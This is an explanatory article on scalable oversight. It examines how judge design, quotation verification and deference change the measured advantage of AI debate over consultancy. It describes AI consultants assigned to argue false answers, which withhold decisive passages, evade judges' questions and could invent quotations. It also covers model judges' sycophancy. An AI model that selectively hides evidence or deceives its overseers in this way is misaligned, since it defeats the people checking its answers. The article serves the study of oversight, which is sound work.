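# How judge design changes the measured advantage of debate over consultancy

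## What does it mean to say that debate beats consultancy?

Debate and consultancy are two ways for a person, or a weaker AI model, to check a stronger AI model's answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides which answer is correct. In consultancy, one AI system, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Both are methods of scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. Since 2023, several experiments have found that judges decide more accurately after debate than after consultancy, and researchers cite the difference as evidence that debate works.

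In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, a reward model learns to imitate the ratings, and developers then train the original model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This works while the raters can tell a true answer from a false one. Where they can't, training teaches the model to sound truthful rather than to be truthful, so the raters need help. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. They hypothesized that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater who makes a false claim risks having an equally capable opponent refute it, and the judge only has to follow the dispute.

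Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as a baseline for debate in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023). They designed it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a single expert may be arguing for a falsehood, the judge cannot tell, and nobody objects. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that chatbot users are already in a setup structured like a consultancy when they decide whether to accept a single model's answer.

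### One question under both protocols

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) includes a transcript about a science-fiction story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. The question was who Teena is and what she does in the first two chapters. In both answers, she is the friend and neighbour of a boy called Eddie and joins him on a hike. In answer A, they hike to look for uranium, find none, and eat lunch. In answer B, Eddie teaches her about isotopes during the hike.

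The debater for B quoted a passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive, which looks like strong evidence on its own. The debater for A replied that the explanation comes later, over dinner, and quoted Teena's mother asking Eddie what a radioisotope is. The debater for B then argued instead that Teena's education runs through the whole story. The judge noticed that the lesson and the hike were separate events and chose A, the correct answer, with 85% confidence.

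A consultant assigned to B on the same question can use the same passage about isotopes, and no opponent will bring up the dinner. The judge can ask where the conversation takes place, but only if the judge thinks to, and the consultant chooses which quotation to give in reply.

In one consultancy from the same experiments, the judge had to decide why nobody in a small town has heard of a man named Haron Gorka. The correct answer is that he is an interstellar visitor, but the consultant was assigned to argue that he is using a fake name. It quoted the post office worker and the police, none of whom knew him. The judge sensibly asked whether Gorka might be using an alias because he is an interstellar visitor. The consultant replied that nothing in the text showed the townspeople were aware of such a visitor, and returned to the post office evidence. The judge never saw a line in the story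 about visiting every habitable star system from a home near Canopus, which would have more or less settled the matter. The judge leaned towards the fake name at 55% confidence, which counts as an error in measuring accuracy, just as a confident wrong answer would.

### The advantage as a difference of two scores

The debate advantage is the judge's score after debate minus its score after consultancy, on the same questions and by the same measure. If the judge scores 80% after debate and 70% after consultancy, the advantage is 10 points. It would double if the debaters improved and the debate score rose to 90%. It would also double, without any improvement in the debate score, if the consultancy score fell to 60% because the consultants became better at defending wrong answers or the judge became more gullible.

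To see where a difference comes from, one needs another score: the judge's result with no argument from anyone, the no-transcript baseline. Call it B. Then

D − C = (D − B) + (B − C).

The first bracket is how much debate raised the judge's score above the baseline, and the second is how much consultancy lowered it. If B is 60%, a debate score of 80% and a consultancy score of 70% mean that both protocols helped, debate by 20 points and consultancy by 10. If B is 75%, the same scores mean that debate helped by 5 points and consultancy hurt by 5. The baseline also guards against misreading a high score after debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) point out in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that such a score may reflect only what the judge already knew.

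The consultancy score is itself an average. In the standard form, experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer half the time, or they run every question both ways. Hence

C = ½ × (accuracy with a correct consultant + accuracy with an incorrect consultant).

A judge that believes every consultant scores 100% on one half and 0% on the other, which averages to 50%, the same as a coin. A little rearranging shows what the average rewards. With a correct consultant, the judge is right when it accepts the answer. With an incorrect consultant, it is right when it refuses. If the judge accepts a share *a* of the correct consultants and a share *b* of the incorrect ones, then

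C = ½ × (*a* + 1 − *b*) = ½ + ½ × (*a* − *b*).

So the judge's score depends only on the gap between the two acceptance rates. A trusting judge that accepts 90% of correct consultants and 50% of incorrect ones scores 70%, the same as a sceptical judge that accepts 60% and 20%. Extreme trust limits the score because it leaves little room for a gap. A judge that accepts 95% of incorrect consultants can score at most 52.5%, even if it accepts every correct one.

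Assigning the consultant's answer by coin toss makes sense because it gives the judge even odds at the start, as in a debate between two answers, where one side is always right. But it also makes consultancy less realistic. Michael and colleagues note that a model trained with RLHF may be right more than half the time, and a judge that simply deferred to such a model would then do better than chance. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, think the 50/50 assignment probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. Some experiments therefore let the consultant choose which answer to defend.

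### Accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are right, is a reasonable measure while the assignment is balanced. It can mislead when speakers produce their own answers, because capable speakers are often right and a judge can score well by approving everything. Suppose 80 of 100 proposed answers are correct. A judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 80%. A second judge that approves 64 of the 80 correct answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones is plainly more useful, but its accuracy is also 80%.

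Macro-F1 distinguishes the two judges. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect". A verdict's F1 score is twice the number of times the judge gave it rightly, divided by the number of times the judge gave it plus the number of times it should have. The judge that approves everything scores 160/180, or 0.89, on "correct" and zero on "incorrect", for an average of 0.44. The discriminating judge scores 128/148, or 0.86, on "correct" and 32/52, or 0.62, on "incorrect", for an average of 0.74.

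Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, report macro-F1 for this reason. In their experiments a model writes its own solution, the proportion of correct solutions varies from task to task, and consultancy in particular makes judges more likely to approve. For training, approving a wrong answer is arguably worse than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for flawed reasoning.

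### Hidden texts and visible problems

Most of the early evidence comes from a single dataset, QuALITY, which contains multiple-choice questions about long texts. The debate experiments use its science-fiction stories, which are mostly decades old and roughly 6,000 or 7,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They use only its hard questions, which readers with unlimited time got right but most readers with 45 seconds to look at the story got wrong. From each question's four options, the experimenters keep the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

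In the hidden-text setting, the speakers read the whole story, while the judge gets only the question, the two answers and whatever the speakers choose to reveal, including short quotations that software checks against the text. General knowledge is of little use because the stories are invented. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The quotations they saw covered, on average, 3.5% of the story in debates between humans and 5.8% in human consultancies.

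In the visible-problem setting, the judge sees all of a mathematics problem, logic puzzle or piece of code but reasons less well than the speakers. Kenton and colleagues tested both this setting and the hidden-text setting, using nine tasks and model judges. Debate beat assigned consultancy on all the tasks. It also beat the no-transcript baseline, in which the judge answers alone, on the hidden-text tasks, but its advantage over that baseline was small or absent on the others. If debate beats consultancy without improving on the baseline, the consultant must have made the judge do worse than it would alone, so the whole advantage lies in the term B − C.

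Debate beating consultancy is therefore evidence for different things in the hidden-text and visible-problem settings. A judge who cannot read the story depends on the speakers for facts, and a second speaker supplies more of them, especially those the first would rather leave out. Part of debate's advantage in that setting comes from giving the judge more information from the text. A judge who can see the whole problem already has the facts and can ignore the speakers. Debate might still help by identifying the step that fails, but only if the judge can check whether that step is wrong.

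### The two headline experiments

Michael and colleagues ran the first experiment in which debate clearly beat consultancy on QuALITY. Earlier one-turn and two-turn debates had failed to improve judges' accuracy on the dataset. Nineteen people, twelve of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. GPT-4 replaced the human speakers in some sessions, but the judges were always human. Judges could question the speakers and decided when to stop. The consultant had twice the length limit of a single debater, so that a round of consultancy could hold as much text as a round of debate. The 413 sessions comprised 154 human debates, 96 human consultancies, 87 AI debates and 76 AI consultancies.

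Khan and colleagues replaced the human speakers with language models. In their main human experiment, copies of GPT-4-Turbo argued over 47 questions before 21 paid judges. The researchers had picked these judges from 30 recruits, based on how well they agreed with one another and the quality of their written explanations. Each session lasted three rounds. Debaters had up to 150 words per argument and consultants up to 300, so the arguments in either format could total at most 900 words. Every judge read finished transcripts in some sessions and questioned the speakers during others. Accuracy in debate was the same either way. The test phase yielded 953 human judgements. The researchers also had language models judge.

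| Experiment | Debate | Consultancy | Debate advantage | No-transcript baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers, human judges | 84% | 74% | +10 points | none |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 speakers, human judges | 78% | 80% | −2 points | none |
| Khan and colleagues, model speakers, human judges | 88% | 78% | +10 points | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues, model speakers, model judges | 76% | 54% | +22 points | 48% |

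The ten-point advantage with human speakers was narrowly statistically significant (p = 0.04). With GPT-4 speaking, Michael and colleagues detected no difference between the protocols. Replacing GPT-4 with skilled humans shifted the gap by twelve points, raising the debate score by six and lowering the consultancy score by six. The consultancy score fell partly because the humans were better at defending wrong answers. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time, while GPT-4 was so poor at it that judges were right more often when it was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). The comparison is a little rough because the team began collecting data in February 2023 but added consultancy in June and the AI speakers in July, and the participants changed in the meantime.

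In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate's advantage over consultancy for human judges was statistically significant both with finished transcripts (p = 0.001) and with live questioning (p = 0.048). In 74% of the wrong consultancy decisions, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer, as happened with Haron Gorka. In 67% of the wrong debate decisions, the debater defending the correct answer had instead chosen its quotations badly.

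In both rows for Khan and colleagues, the speakers were models and only the kind of judge differed. Debate's advantage over consultancy was more than twice as large for model judges as for human judges. Debate raised scores 28 points above the baseline for both kinds of judge, while consultancy raised them 18 points for humans and 6 for models. By this measure, the larger advantage for model judges comes entirely from consultancy helping them less. Their consultancy score of 54% means that they accepted correct consultants only 8 points more often than incorrect ones, compared with 56 points for human judges.

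The baseline figures are weak evidence, since the 60% for humans comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions. But humans outscored models by 12 points after debate and by 24 points after consultancy, and that pattern does not depend on the baselines.

### What belongs to the judge

An experimenter comparing debate with consultancy has to make several decisions about the judge, few of which follow from the definition of either protocol. The judge may be a student debater, a paid annotator or one of several language models, and may or may not have prior beliefs about the question. The judge may also have aids for weighing evidence, such as the mark that shows a quotation is genuine. Instructions vary too. Khan and colleagues told their model judges not to trust quotations without the mark, while Michael and colleagues asked their human judges to work out which answer the question's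 author had labelled correct.

The scoring rule also matters. Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by the logarithm (base 2) of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round. A judge who declares 50/50 at the outset and stops gets −1. The average score was −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 in human consultancies. Judges in human consultancy were 74% accurate, far better than chance, but on average they would have scored higher by declaring 50/50 at the outset, because they took so many rounds and were sometimes confidently wrong.

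Other decisions concern the speakers: which model argues, how many rounds and words it gets, whether it may choose its side, and whether some procedure selects its most persuasive arguments. Still others concern the task, most importantly whether the text is hidden. All of these can also affect the debate advantage, but they change the transcript or the problem, whereas a new judge can read the old transcripts. In re-judging, an experimenter gives a fixed set of debates and consultancies to another model, or rewords the judge's instructions, and measures how the gap changes. Any change then comes from the judge, apart from chance variation in a judge model's output. The comparison of humans and models above is only a loose version of this, because human and model judges differ in many ways at once.

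The debate advantage in the headline results could be a property of the protocol or partly a product of the judge. If it is a property of the protocol, an opponent brings out what a lone advisor leaves out, any competent judge benefits, and re-judging should leave an advantage of similar size. If it is partly a product of the judge, the experiments paired consultancy with judges who tended to believe a single confident advisor or could not use the evidence in front of them, and a different judge would shrink or widen the gap on the same transcripts. Both readings can be partly true, and the Gorka transcript fits either. The line about Canopus was missing because the protocol provided no opponent to quote it. But the judge also went along with the consultant after asking the right question and getting no real answer.

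## How much of the advantage depends on verified quotations?

The quotations that software has matched to the story are the only part of a transcript that judges in the QuALITY experiments can be sure is real. Even real quotations can be selective, as they were when the consultant defended the wrong answer about Haron Gorka. If the software helps judges more in debate than in consultancy, some of the debate advantage comes from the software and might not carry over to questions where no such tool exists. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their results hold only for setups with verified evidence. Without it, they write, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a version of the story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to find out. A consultant could do the same, though, so the software may raise both scores without changing the difference between them.

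### How the quotation tool works

Speakers are instructed to put any passage they copy from the story between special tags. After a speaker finishes its argument, the software searches the story for each tagged passage as one unbroken string, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the passage as verified if it finds an exact match and as unverified otherwise. It leaves passages in ordinary quotation marks unlabeled, and judges are told to treat those as unverified too. Model judges read the labels as tags in the transcript, while human judges see verified quotations in green and unverified ones in yellow.

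The labels stay in the transcript for later rounds, so a debater can see which of its opponent's quotations failed the check. Debaters' instructions say that the judge will give credit for verified quotations and for exposing an opponent's misleading quotation. Consultants have no opponent, and their instructions say to pick quotations that support their own answer more than the other one, and to remember that winning matters more than absolute honesty. Debaters got this advice only in interactive debate, where the judge questions them between rounds. Human judges were equally accurate in both versions of debate, so the difference in advice probably explains little of the debate advantage.

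### Genuine quotations, false conclusion

Suppose a story contains these three sentences, some pages apart: "Marten had always hated the storms." "He packed before dawn, with the wind still rising." "The clinic had given his sister nine days, and the serum was in Port Ellis." The question is why Marten leaves the colony. The correct answer is to fetch medicine for his sister, and the wrong answer is to escape the weather.

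A consultant assigned to the wrong answer quotes the first two sentences, and the software finds both in the story and marks them as verified. The consultant then argues that a man who hates storms and leaves as the wind rises must be fleeing. That conclusion is false, but the software checks only the quotations, not the argument built on them. If the judge asks whether Marten might have had another reason to leave, the consultant can quote another genuine line, about storm damage to his roof.

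The matching rule can verify misleading quotations and reject accurate paraphrases. Any fragment of the text will pass, so if the story reads "Nobody could say that Marten was afraid", the words "Marten was afraid" count as verified. Because the software ignores punctuation, a question can pass as a statement, and a character's lie can pass as the narrator's own words. But a speaker who writes "The clinic gave his sister nine days" fails the check because the wording differs from the story's, even though the meaning is the same. A speaker who joins two distant sentences with an ellipsis also fails.

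The software verifies that the quoted words occur in the story, but only someone who has read the rest can judge whether they are a fair selection. Even an honest speaker has to leave out most of the text, and in consultancy only the consultant knows what was left out. Khan and colleagues observe that a judge who sees no contrary evidence can't easily tell an honest consultant, who has none to show, from a dishonest one who is hiding it. The green highlighting could make this worse by making a selection that nobody has examined seem more credible.

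In a debate, the opponent has also read the story and can quote the sentence about the serum, which gets the same verified mark as the sentences about the storm. Without the mark, the judge would have two speakers with conflicting quotations and no way to tell which of them had invented theirs. Verification is therefore plausibly worth more in debate, where a speaker can use it to correct a misleading selection of quotations, than in consultancy, where it can only confirm that the quotations are real.

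### Judges that ignored the labels

That reasoning assumes the judge pays attention to the labels, but at first the model judges didn't. Khan and colleagues tested this using finished transcripts of debates on 150 questions. They either removed the tags around the quotations or relabelled one debater's verified quotations as unverified, without changing the wording. A judge following the rule should then have moved towards the other debater. With the early instructions, accuracy stayed about the same whichever debater's quotations the researchers had discredited.

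The researchers rewrote the judge's instructions to explain the labels explicitly and say that passages in ordinary quotation marks don't count. The instructions repeat this warning just before the judge answers, and ask the judge to begin its written reasoning by considering whether it can trust each debater on the basis of verified quotations. With this version, accuracy was high when the researchers had discredited the incorrect debater's quotations and low when they had discredited the correct debater's. The judges still sometimes believed unverified quotations after being told not to, which the researchers call sycophancy and list among the biases of their model judges.

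Whether a model judge uses the verification labels may depend on a few sentences in its instructions. With the early instructions, the labels had no measurable effect, so any effect the quotations had on accuracy came from their words alone. This may matter little while the speakers quote honestly. GPT-4-Turbo, the speaker in the main experiments, quoted mostly accurately, while Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo invented more of their quotations. But a speaker trained to persuade a judge that ignores the labels would have a strong incentive to invent quotations. The relabelling test covered only debates, so it doesn't show whether ignoring the labels increases or decreases debate's advantage over consultancy.

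Human judges seem to have depended heavily on the quotations. Of the 21 judges, 16 answered a survey during the preliminary experiments, and 81% of those 16 said they mostly relied on quotations when deciding.

### What the judges never saw

Human judges made 161 wrong decisions in the test phase. They were wrong in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. For each wrong decision, Khan and colleagues read the transcript, the judge's explanation and the relevant parts of the story, and recorded what had gone wrong. A decision could have several causes. The table lists those related to evidence. Its last two columns show the percentage of all sessions in which each cause contributed to a wrong decision, calculated by multiplying the cause's share of the errors by the protocol's error rate.

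| Cause of the wrong decision | Share of wrong consultancies | Share of wrong debates | Share of all consultancies | Share of all debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge could not get key evidence from an incorrect consultant | 74% | n/a | 16% | n/a |
| Speaker for the correct answer chose quotations badly | 13% | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| Correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations | 5% | 26% | 1% | 3% |
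| Correct debater did not respond adequately to the opponent | n/a | 26% | n/a | 3% |
| Judge misread the transcript or missed key evidence | 11% | 25% | 2% | 3% |
| Honest speaker used unverified quotations | 3% | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Hidden evidence contributed to a wrong decision in about 16% of all consultancies. Only about half the consultants were defending a wrong answer, so roughly one in three of those consultants kept the decisive passage from the judge and won. The error rate was ten percentage points higher in consultancy than in debate, so omission was common enough to account for the whole gap. It may not explain all of it, because some judges might have decided wrongly for another reason even if they had seen the missing passage.

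The label for this error also overstates the judges' responsibility. In about half the consultancies, GPT-4-Turbo had already questioned the consultant, and the human judge could only read the finished exchange. Some of the failures to get the evidence were therefore due to the model's questioning.

Most wrong debate decisions also involved missing evidence, but the debater with the correct answer was the one who left it out. Often that debater never quoted a passage from the story that clearly supported its answer or refuted its opponent. In other cases it repeated old quotations when it could have used new ones. An opponent who can supply the omitted passage is clearly useful, but it won't always find the right one.

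Reliance on quotations also has a drawback, which mainly affected debate. In 26% of the debates that judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, and in 14% it required large inferences or guesses beyond the text, compared with 5% and 4% of the consultancies they got wrong. A judge who wants a sentence that proves the answer is at a disadvantage when the answer depends on the mood of a whole scene.

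The error analysis is good evidence that omission misleads judges, but weaker evidence about verification, because every judge had the verification labels. The researchers would have needed consultancies with the same omissions but no green highlighting to test whether the highlighting made a one-sided selection more convincing. They also knew the correct answer and the protocol when they assigned causes to the errors.

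### Debate and consultancy without quotations

Khan and colleagues ran an ablation to see what quotations and arguments each contribute. They tested debate and consultancy in three versions, in which the speakers could use only quotations, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was both speaker and judge. In each protocol, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone, less accurate with quotations and arguments together, and least accurate with arguments alone.

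Removing verified quotations lowered the consultancy score, so they must have helped the judge tell correct consultants from incorrect ones. If they mainly helped dishonest consultants, removing them should have raised the score. The researchers' explanation is that a speaker defending the wrong answer can lie more easily when it doesn't have to quote. The high score with quotations alone fits the story about Marten, in which the two sentences about storms did little harm until the consultant explained what they supposedly meant.

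To show that quotations favour debate, though, it isn't enough that both scores fall without them. Let D and C be the debate and consultancy scores with quotations and arguments, and D′ and C′ the scores with arguments alone. Removing the quotations shrinks the debate advantage by

(D − D′) − (C − C′).

Verified quotations add to debate's advantage only if removing them lowers accuracy more in debate than in consultancy, and the ordering of the three versions doesn't show whether it does. Model judges' headline scores are 76% after debate and 54% after consultancy, a 22-point advantage. If the scores without quotations were 66% and 51%, the advantage would shrink to 15 points, which would mean quotations favour debate. If they were 73% and 49%, it would grow to 24 points, even though accuracy would again fall in both protocols.

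Even if accuracy fell more in debate than in consultancy, the result would be hard to interpret. Consultancy accuracy, at 54%, is already close to chance and can't fall much further unless the judge begins to believe incorrect consultants more often than correct ones. Debate accuracy, at 76%, can fall 26 points before it reaches chance, so the advantage might shrink simply because consultancy had less room to fall. Human judges would make a better test, since they scored 78% after consultancy and have room to do worse in both protocols.

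This ablation also can't isolate the software's effect, because a judge who sees only the arguments loses both the words of the story and the labels. If most of the benefit comes from the words, a judge might do nearly as well with unlabelled quotations, at least while the speakers are honest. Separating the two effects would require a version of each protocol in which the speakers quote freely and the software labels nothing. The ablation shows that quotations help the judge in both protocols, but not whether they help more in debate.

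### When judges could open the story

In the earlier one-turn and two-turn experiments on QuALITY, which found no benefit from debate, the judges could look at the text. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to defend correct and incorrect answers. The writers had up to 500 characters for each argument and supported it with one to three excerpts from the story. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. They could view the whole story, but at around 5,000 words it was far too long to read in that time.

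Some judges got only the story, some also got the excerpts for both answers, and some got the excerpts and the arguments. They could click on an excerpt to see it in context. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the excerpts but no arguments. Those who said in a follow-up survey that they had read the excerpts were significantly more accurate than those who hadn't. Reading the arguments made no significant difference to accuracy, and a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments.

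One possible reason was that the writers had not responded to each other's arguments. In a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore asked writers to rebut the existing arguments, again with excerpts as support. The researchers tried out 32 judges and kept the better half. These judges had access to the story and up to five minutes for each decision, and they could abstain. Under the first payment scheme, it made sense to abstain when less than 60% sure of the answer. A stricter scheme raised this threshold to 75%.

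Reading the arguments and counter-arguments along with the excerpts had no statistically significant effect on judges' accuracy. After both rounds under the first scheme, judges who saw only the excerpts were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, while judges who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%. Excluding abstentions, accuracy was 81% without the arguments and 78% with them. Under the stricter scheme, both groups reached 83%.

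Neither experiment included consultancy, so these null results don't contradict the debate advantage. Both compared judges who had excerpts from both sides with judges who had the same excerpts plus arguments. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, consultancy judges had quotations chosen by one side, and judges in the no-transcript baseline had none. Debate's 28-point gain over that baseline therefore includes the value of the quotations, whereas Parrish and colleagues gave excerpts to all the judges they compared. Their judges could also look for what a speaker had left out, as judges in visible-problem settings can.

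Together with the ablation, the null results suggest that a second speaker helps more by selecting additional evidence than by arguing about it. The effect of extra rounds is consistent with this. Debaters write their opening arguments at the same time and can't reply to each other until the second round, yet Khan and colleagues found that model judges were most accurate after only one or two rounds. This would make sense if the opponent helps mainly by presenting its own passages, some of which the other side would never have quoted, and less by correcting omissions. The evidence is more mixed for human judges, since a quarter of their wrong decisions in debate involved a correct debater who had failed to answer its opponent properly.

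### How partial checking can mislead

A judge that can check only a few points may give them too much weight, and could end up less accurate than a judge that can't check anything and has to weigh each case as a whole. A true but irrelevant statement can pass the check and make the speaker's entire case look sound, or a statement that is true in substance can fail on a technicality and discredit the speaker who was right.

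How far a verified quotation should move the judge depends on how easily the speaker could have found one like it if its answer were wrong:

odds after = odds before × P(finds such a quotation, if right) ÷ P(finds such a quotation, if wrong).

Suppose a speaker could find a passage as suggestive as the one about Marten and the storms in 90% of cases where its answer is right and 60% of cases where it is wrong. Such a passage is 1.5 times as likely to be found when the answer is right, so a judge who began with 50% confidence in the answer should move to 60%. A judge who treats the green highlighting as confirmation of the answer itself might move to 90%.

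In the QuALITY experiments, this ratio is probably close to 1 for many quotations. Khan and colleagues recommend the dataset partly because its stories contain many passages that make the wrong answer seem true, which the debater on the wrong side can quote. A verified quotation in favour of an answer is therefore weak evidence for it. In a debate the judge can see this, because both sides have verified quotations. In a consultancy the judge sees quotations from only one side, so a naive judge is more likely to be overconfident. This is perhaps the best reason to suspect that verification widens the debate advantage. But in the ablation's consultancies the judge did better with quotations than without them, so any such harm must have been smaller than the benefit of quoting.

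In the relabelling test, the researchers marked the correct debater's genuine quotations as unverified, and the strictly instructed judge became less accurate even though the words were the same. A failed check can also hurt an honest speaker who misquotes a single word. This was rare in practice, as unverified quotations by an honest speaker contributed to 3% of the wrong judgments in consultancy and none of those in debate.

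Matching strings is about as reliable as a check can be, but other subjects will need other kinds of checks. Khan and colleagues suggest simulators for mathematical arguments and experimental data for physics. They also point out that a stronger model may know things that it can't easily cite and that no tool can easily verify. A judge told to trust only verified evidence couldn't distinguish an honest debater who relied on such knowledge from one who was making things up.

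## Do judges favour the advisor who speaks alone, first or most confidently?

A judge who can't fully check an argument may rely on other cues, such as who is speaking, in what order, for how long and in what tone. Some of these cues exist in only one protocol. For example, a consultant speaks unopposed, while in some debates one side gets the last word. Relying on such a cue can make a judge less accurate in only one protocol, which changes the measured advantage of debate even if the speakers' arguments stay the same.

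### A simple model of deference

Deference is the tendency to accept an advisor's answer whatever the quality of the argument. To see how much it could matter, imagine a judge who accepts the consultant's answer with probability *d* and otherwise decides alone, with accuracy *s*. If the consultant is right with probability *p*, the judge's score is

C = *d* × *p* + (1 − *d*) × *s*.

In the hypothetical numbers below, the judge is right 70% of the time when it decides alone, and its score after debate stays at 76%.

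| How often the consultant is right | Deference (*d*) | Consultancy score | Debate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 70% | +6 points |
| 50% | 0.5 | 60% | +16 points |
| 50% | 0.8 | 54% | +22 points |
| 90% | 0 | 70% | +6 points |
| 90% | 0.5 | 80% | −4 points |
| 90% | 0.8 | 86% | −10 points |

When the consultant is right half the time, raising the judge's deference to the consultant from 0 to 0.8 increases debate's advantage from 6 points to 22, although the debates are no better. When the consultant is right 90% of the time, a judge with deference 0.8 scores 86% in consultancy, and consultancy beats debate.

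Rewriting the formula as C = *s* + *d* × (*p* − *s*) makes the reason easier to see. Deference moves the score from the judge's own accuracy towards the consultant's, so it lowers the score only if the consultant is right less often than the judge. Standard consultancy fixes *p* at 50%, so deference lowers the score of every judge who would otherwise score above 50%.

The third row of the table has the same scores, 76% and 54%, as the model judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues. That isn't evidence that those judges deferred 80% of the time, because a judge who never defers and is right 54% of the time alone would have the same average score.

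The model treats judges as deferring regardless of an argument's quality, though real judges accept good arguments more often than bad ones. It treats *s* as a property of the judge alone, though the consultant's quotations also help the judge decide. It ignores judges who distrust advisors. It also holds the debate score fixed, though a judge who is easily swayed in consultancy may be easily swayed in debate too.

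### Accuracy with correct and incorrect consultants

We learn more from the consultancy score by splitting it according to whether the consultant was right than by averaging. In the model, a judge that defers is right when the consultant is correct and wrong when the consultant is incorrect. Its accuracy is therefore *d* + (1 − *d*) × *s* with correct consultants and (1 − *d*) × *s* with incorrect ones, and the difference is *d*, the rate at which the judge defers.

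Khan and colleagues found that human judges scored lower in consultancy because of the incorrect consultants. Accuracy with incorrect consultants varied widely from judge to judge, while accuracy with correct consultants was quite similar to that in debate. If average accuracy with correct consultants was 88%, as in debate, the overall consultancy score of 78% implies about 68% with incorrect ones. On those figures *d* is about 0.2 and *s* about 85%. A judge with the same *s* and no deference would score 85%, which would shrink the debate advantage from ten points to three.

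The researchers' reading of the transcripts suggests that trust played a much smaller part. They attributed 14% of the wrong consultancy decisions to overly trusting judges, meaning those who went along with an incorrect consultant despite having seen no plausible evidence. Judges were wrong in 22% of consultancies, so these errors occurred in about 3% of all consultancies. Without them, the consultancy score would have risen from 78% to about 81%, and debate would still have led by seven points.

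The two estimates differ because *d* measures how often a judge goes along with the consultant, whether or not the judge has good reason to. A judge who has seen three genuine quotations for an answer and none against it has some reason to accept it. Since most wrong consultancy decisions involved evidence that the judge never saw, much of the apparent deference in the model may be a sensible response to a one-sided case.

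The two overlap, though. The verdict on Haron Gorka could be described as a failure to get the evidence or as too much trust, because a more suspicious judge would have counted the evasive reply against the consultant. The 14% is probably a low estimate that covers only the cases in which the consultant had offered nothing plausible.

People don't always defer to a lone advisor. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, judges who consulted GPT-4 were right more often when it was lying (87%) than when it was honest (74%). Taken literally, that makes *d* equal to −0.13, which is impossible for a probability. Those judges either distrusted the consultant or found its false arguments easy to spot.

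Model judges seem more inclined to agree with the consultant. Khan and colleagues ran consultancies of up to six rounds, with a model asking the questions, and the judges' accuracy rose as the rounds went on. Both correct and incorrect consultants became less persuasive with each round. The researchers suggest that asking more questions made the judge less sycophantic towards the consultant. The simple model produces this pattern when *d* falls. With *s* at 70%, lowering *d* from 0.8 to 0.6 reduces accuracy with correct consultants from 94% to 88% and raises it with incorrect ones from 14% to 28%, so the average rises from 54% to 58%. Extra rounds didn't help judges in debate, so the size of the debate advantage depends partly on how many rounds the experimenter runs.

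Taking the majority of a judge's repeated verdicts should remove some random mistakes, but not those that arise because the judge consistently leans towards the consultant or never saw the decisive evidence. When GPT-4-Turbo judged the same transcripts several times, majority voting raised its accuracy by four points in debate and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancy. Pooling the verdicts of different people raised accuracy in both protocols, by as much as ten points. This fits the wide variation among the human judges, some of whom resisted incorrect consultants far better than others.

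### Advisors who are usually right

Outside these experiments, a person who consults an AI system usually has reason to think it is right more often than not. To study how people treat such an advisor, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 participants four difficult questions each, on medicine, contract law, the law of evidence and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants answered alone, discussed the question with a language model, and answered again. They knew that the model was right most of the time but not always. The researchers had chosen the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four.

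Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation. They would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's answer. With *s* at 55% and *p* at 75%, the formula gives *d* = 0.8. The participants deferred heavily, and would have scored higher by deferring more. An experimenter who saw only the improvement from 55% to 71% might conclude that the participants had supervised the model well, when on average their own judgment had lowered their score below the model's 75%.

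Half the participants had also read two arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer. The conversation swayed these participants less. It multiplied the odds they gave to the model's answer by about three, compared with about five for the other participants. In an exploratory analysis, the arguments made participants more accurate on the questions that the model got wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly (73% with the arguments, 69% without), and participants' stated probabilities were slightly worse with the arguments.

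The result suggests why a second side can help more in an experiment than in ordinary use. Opposing arguments helped when the advisor was wrong, which was on a quarter of the questions here. In standard consultancy the advisor is wrong half the time, so the same help would add twice as much to the average. However, the arguments were not a full debate, since neither side answered the other and participants could then question the model at length.

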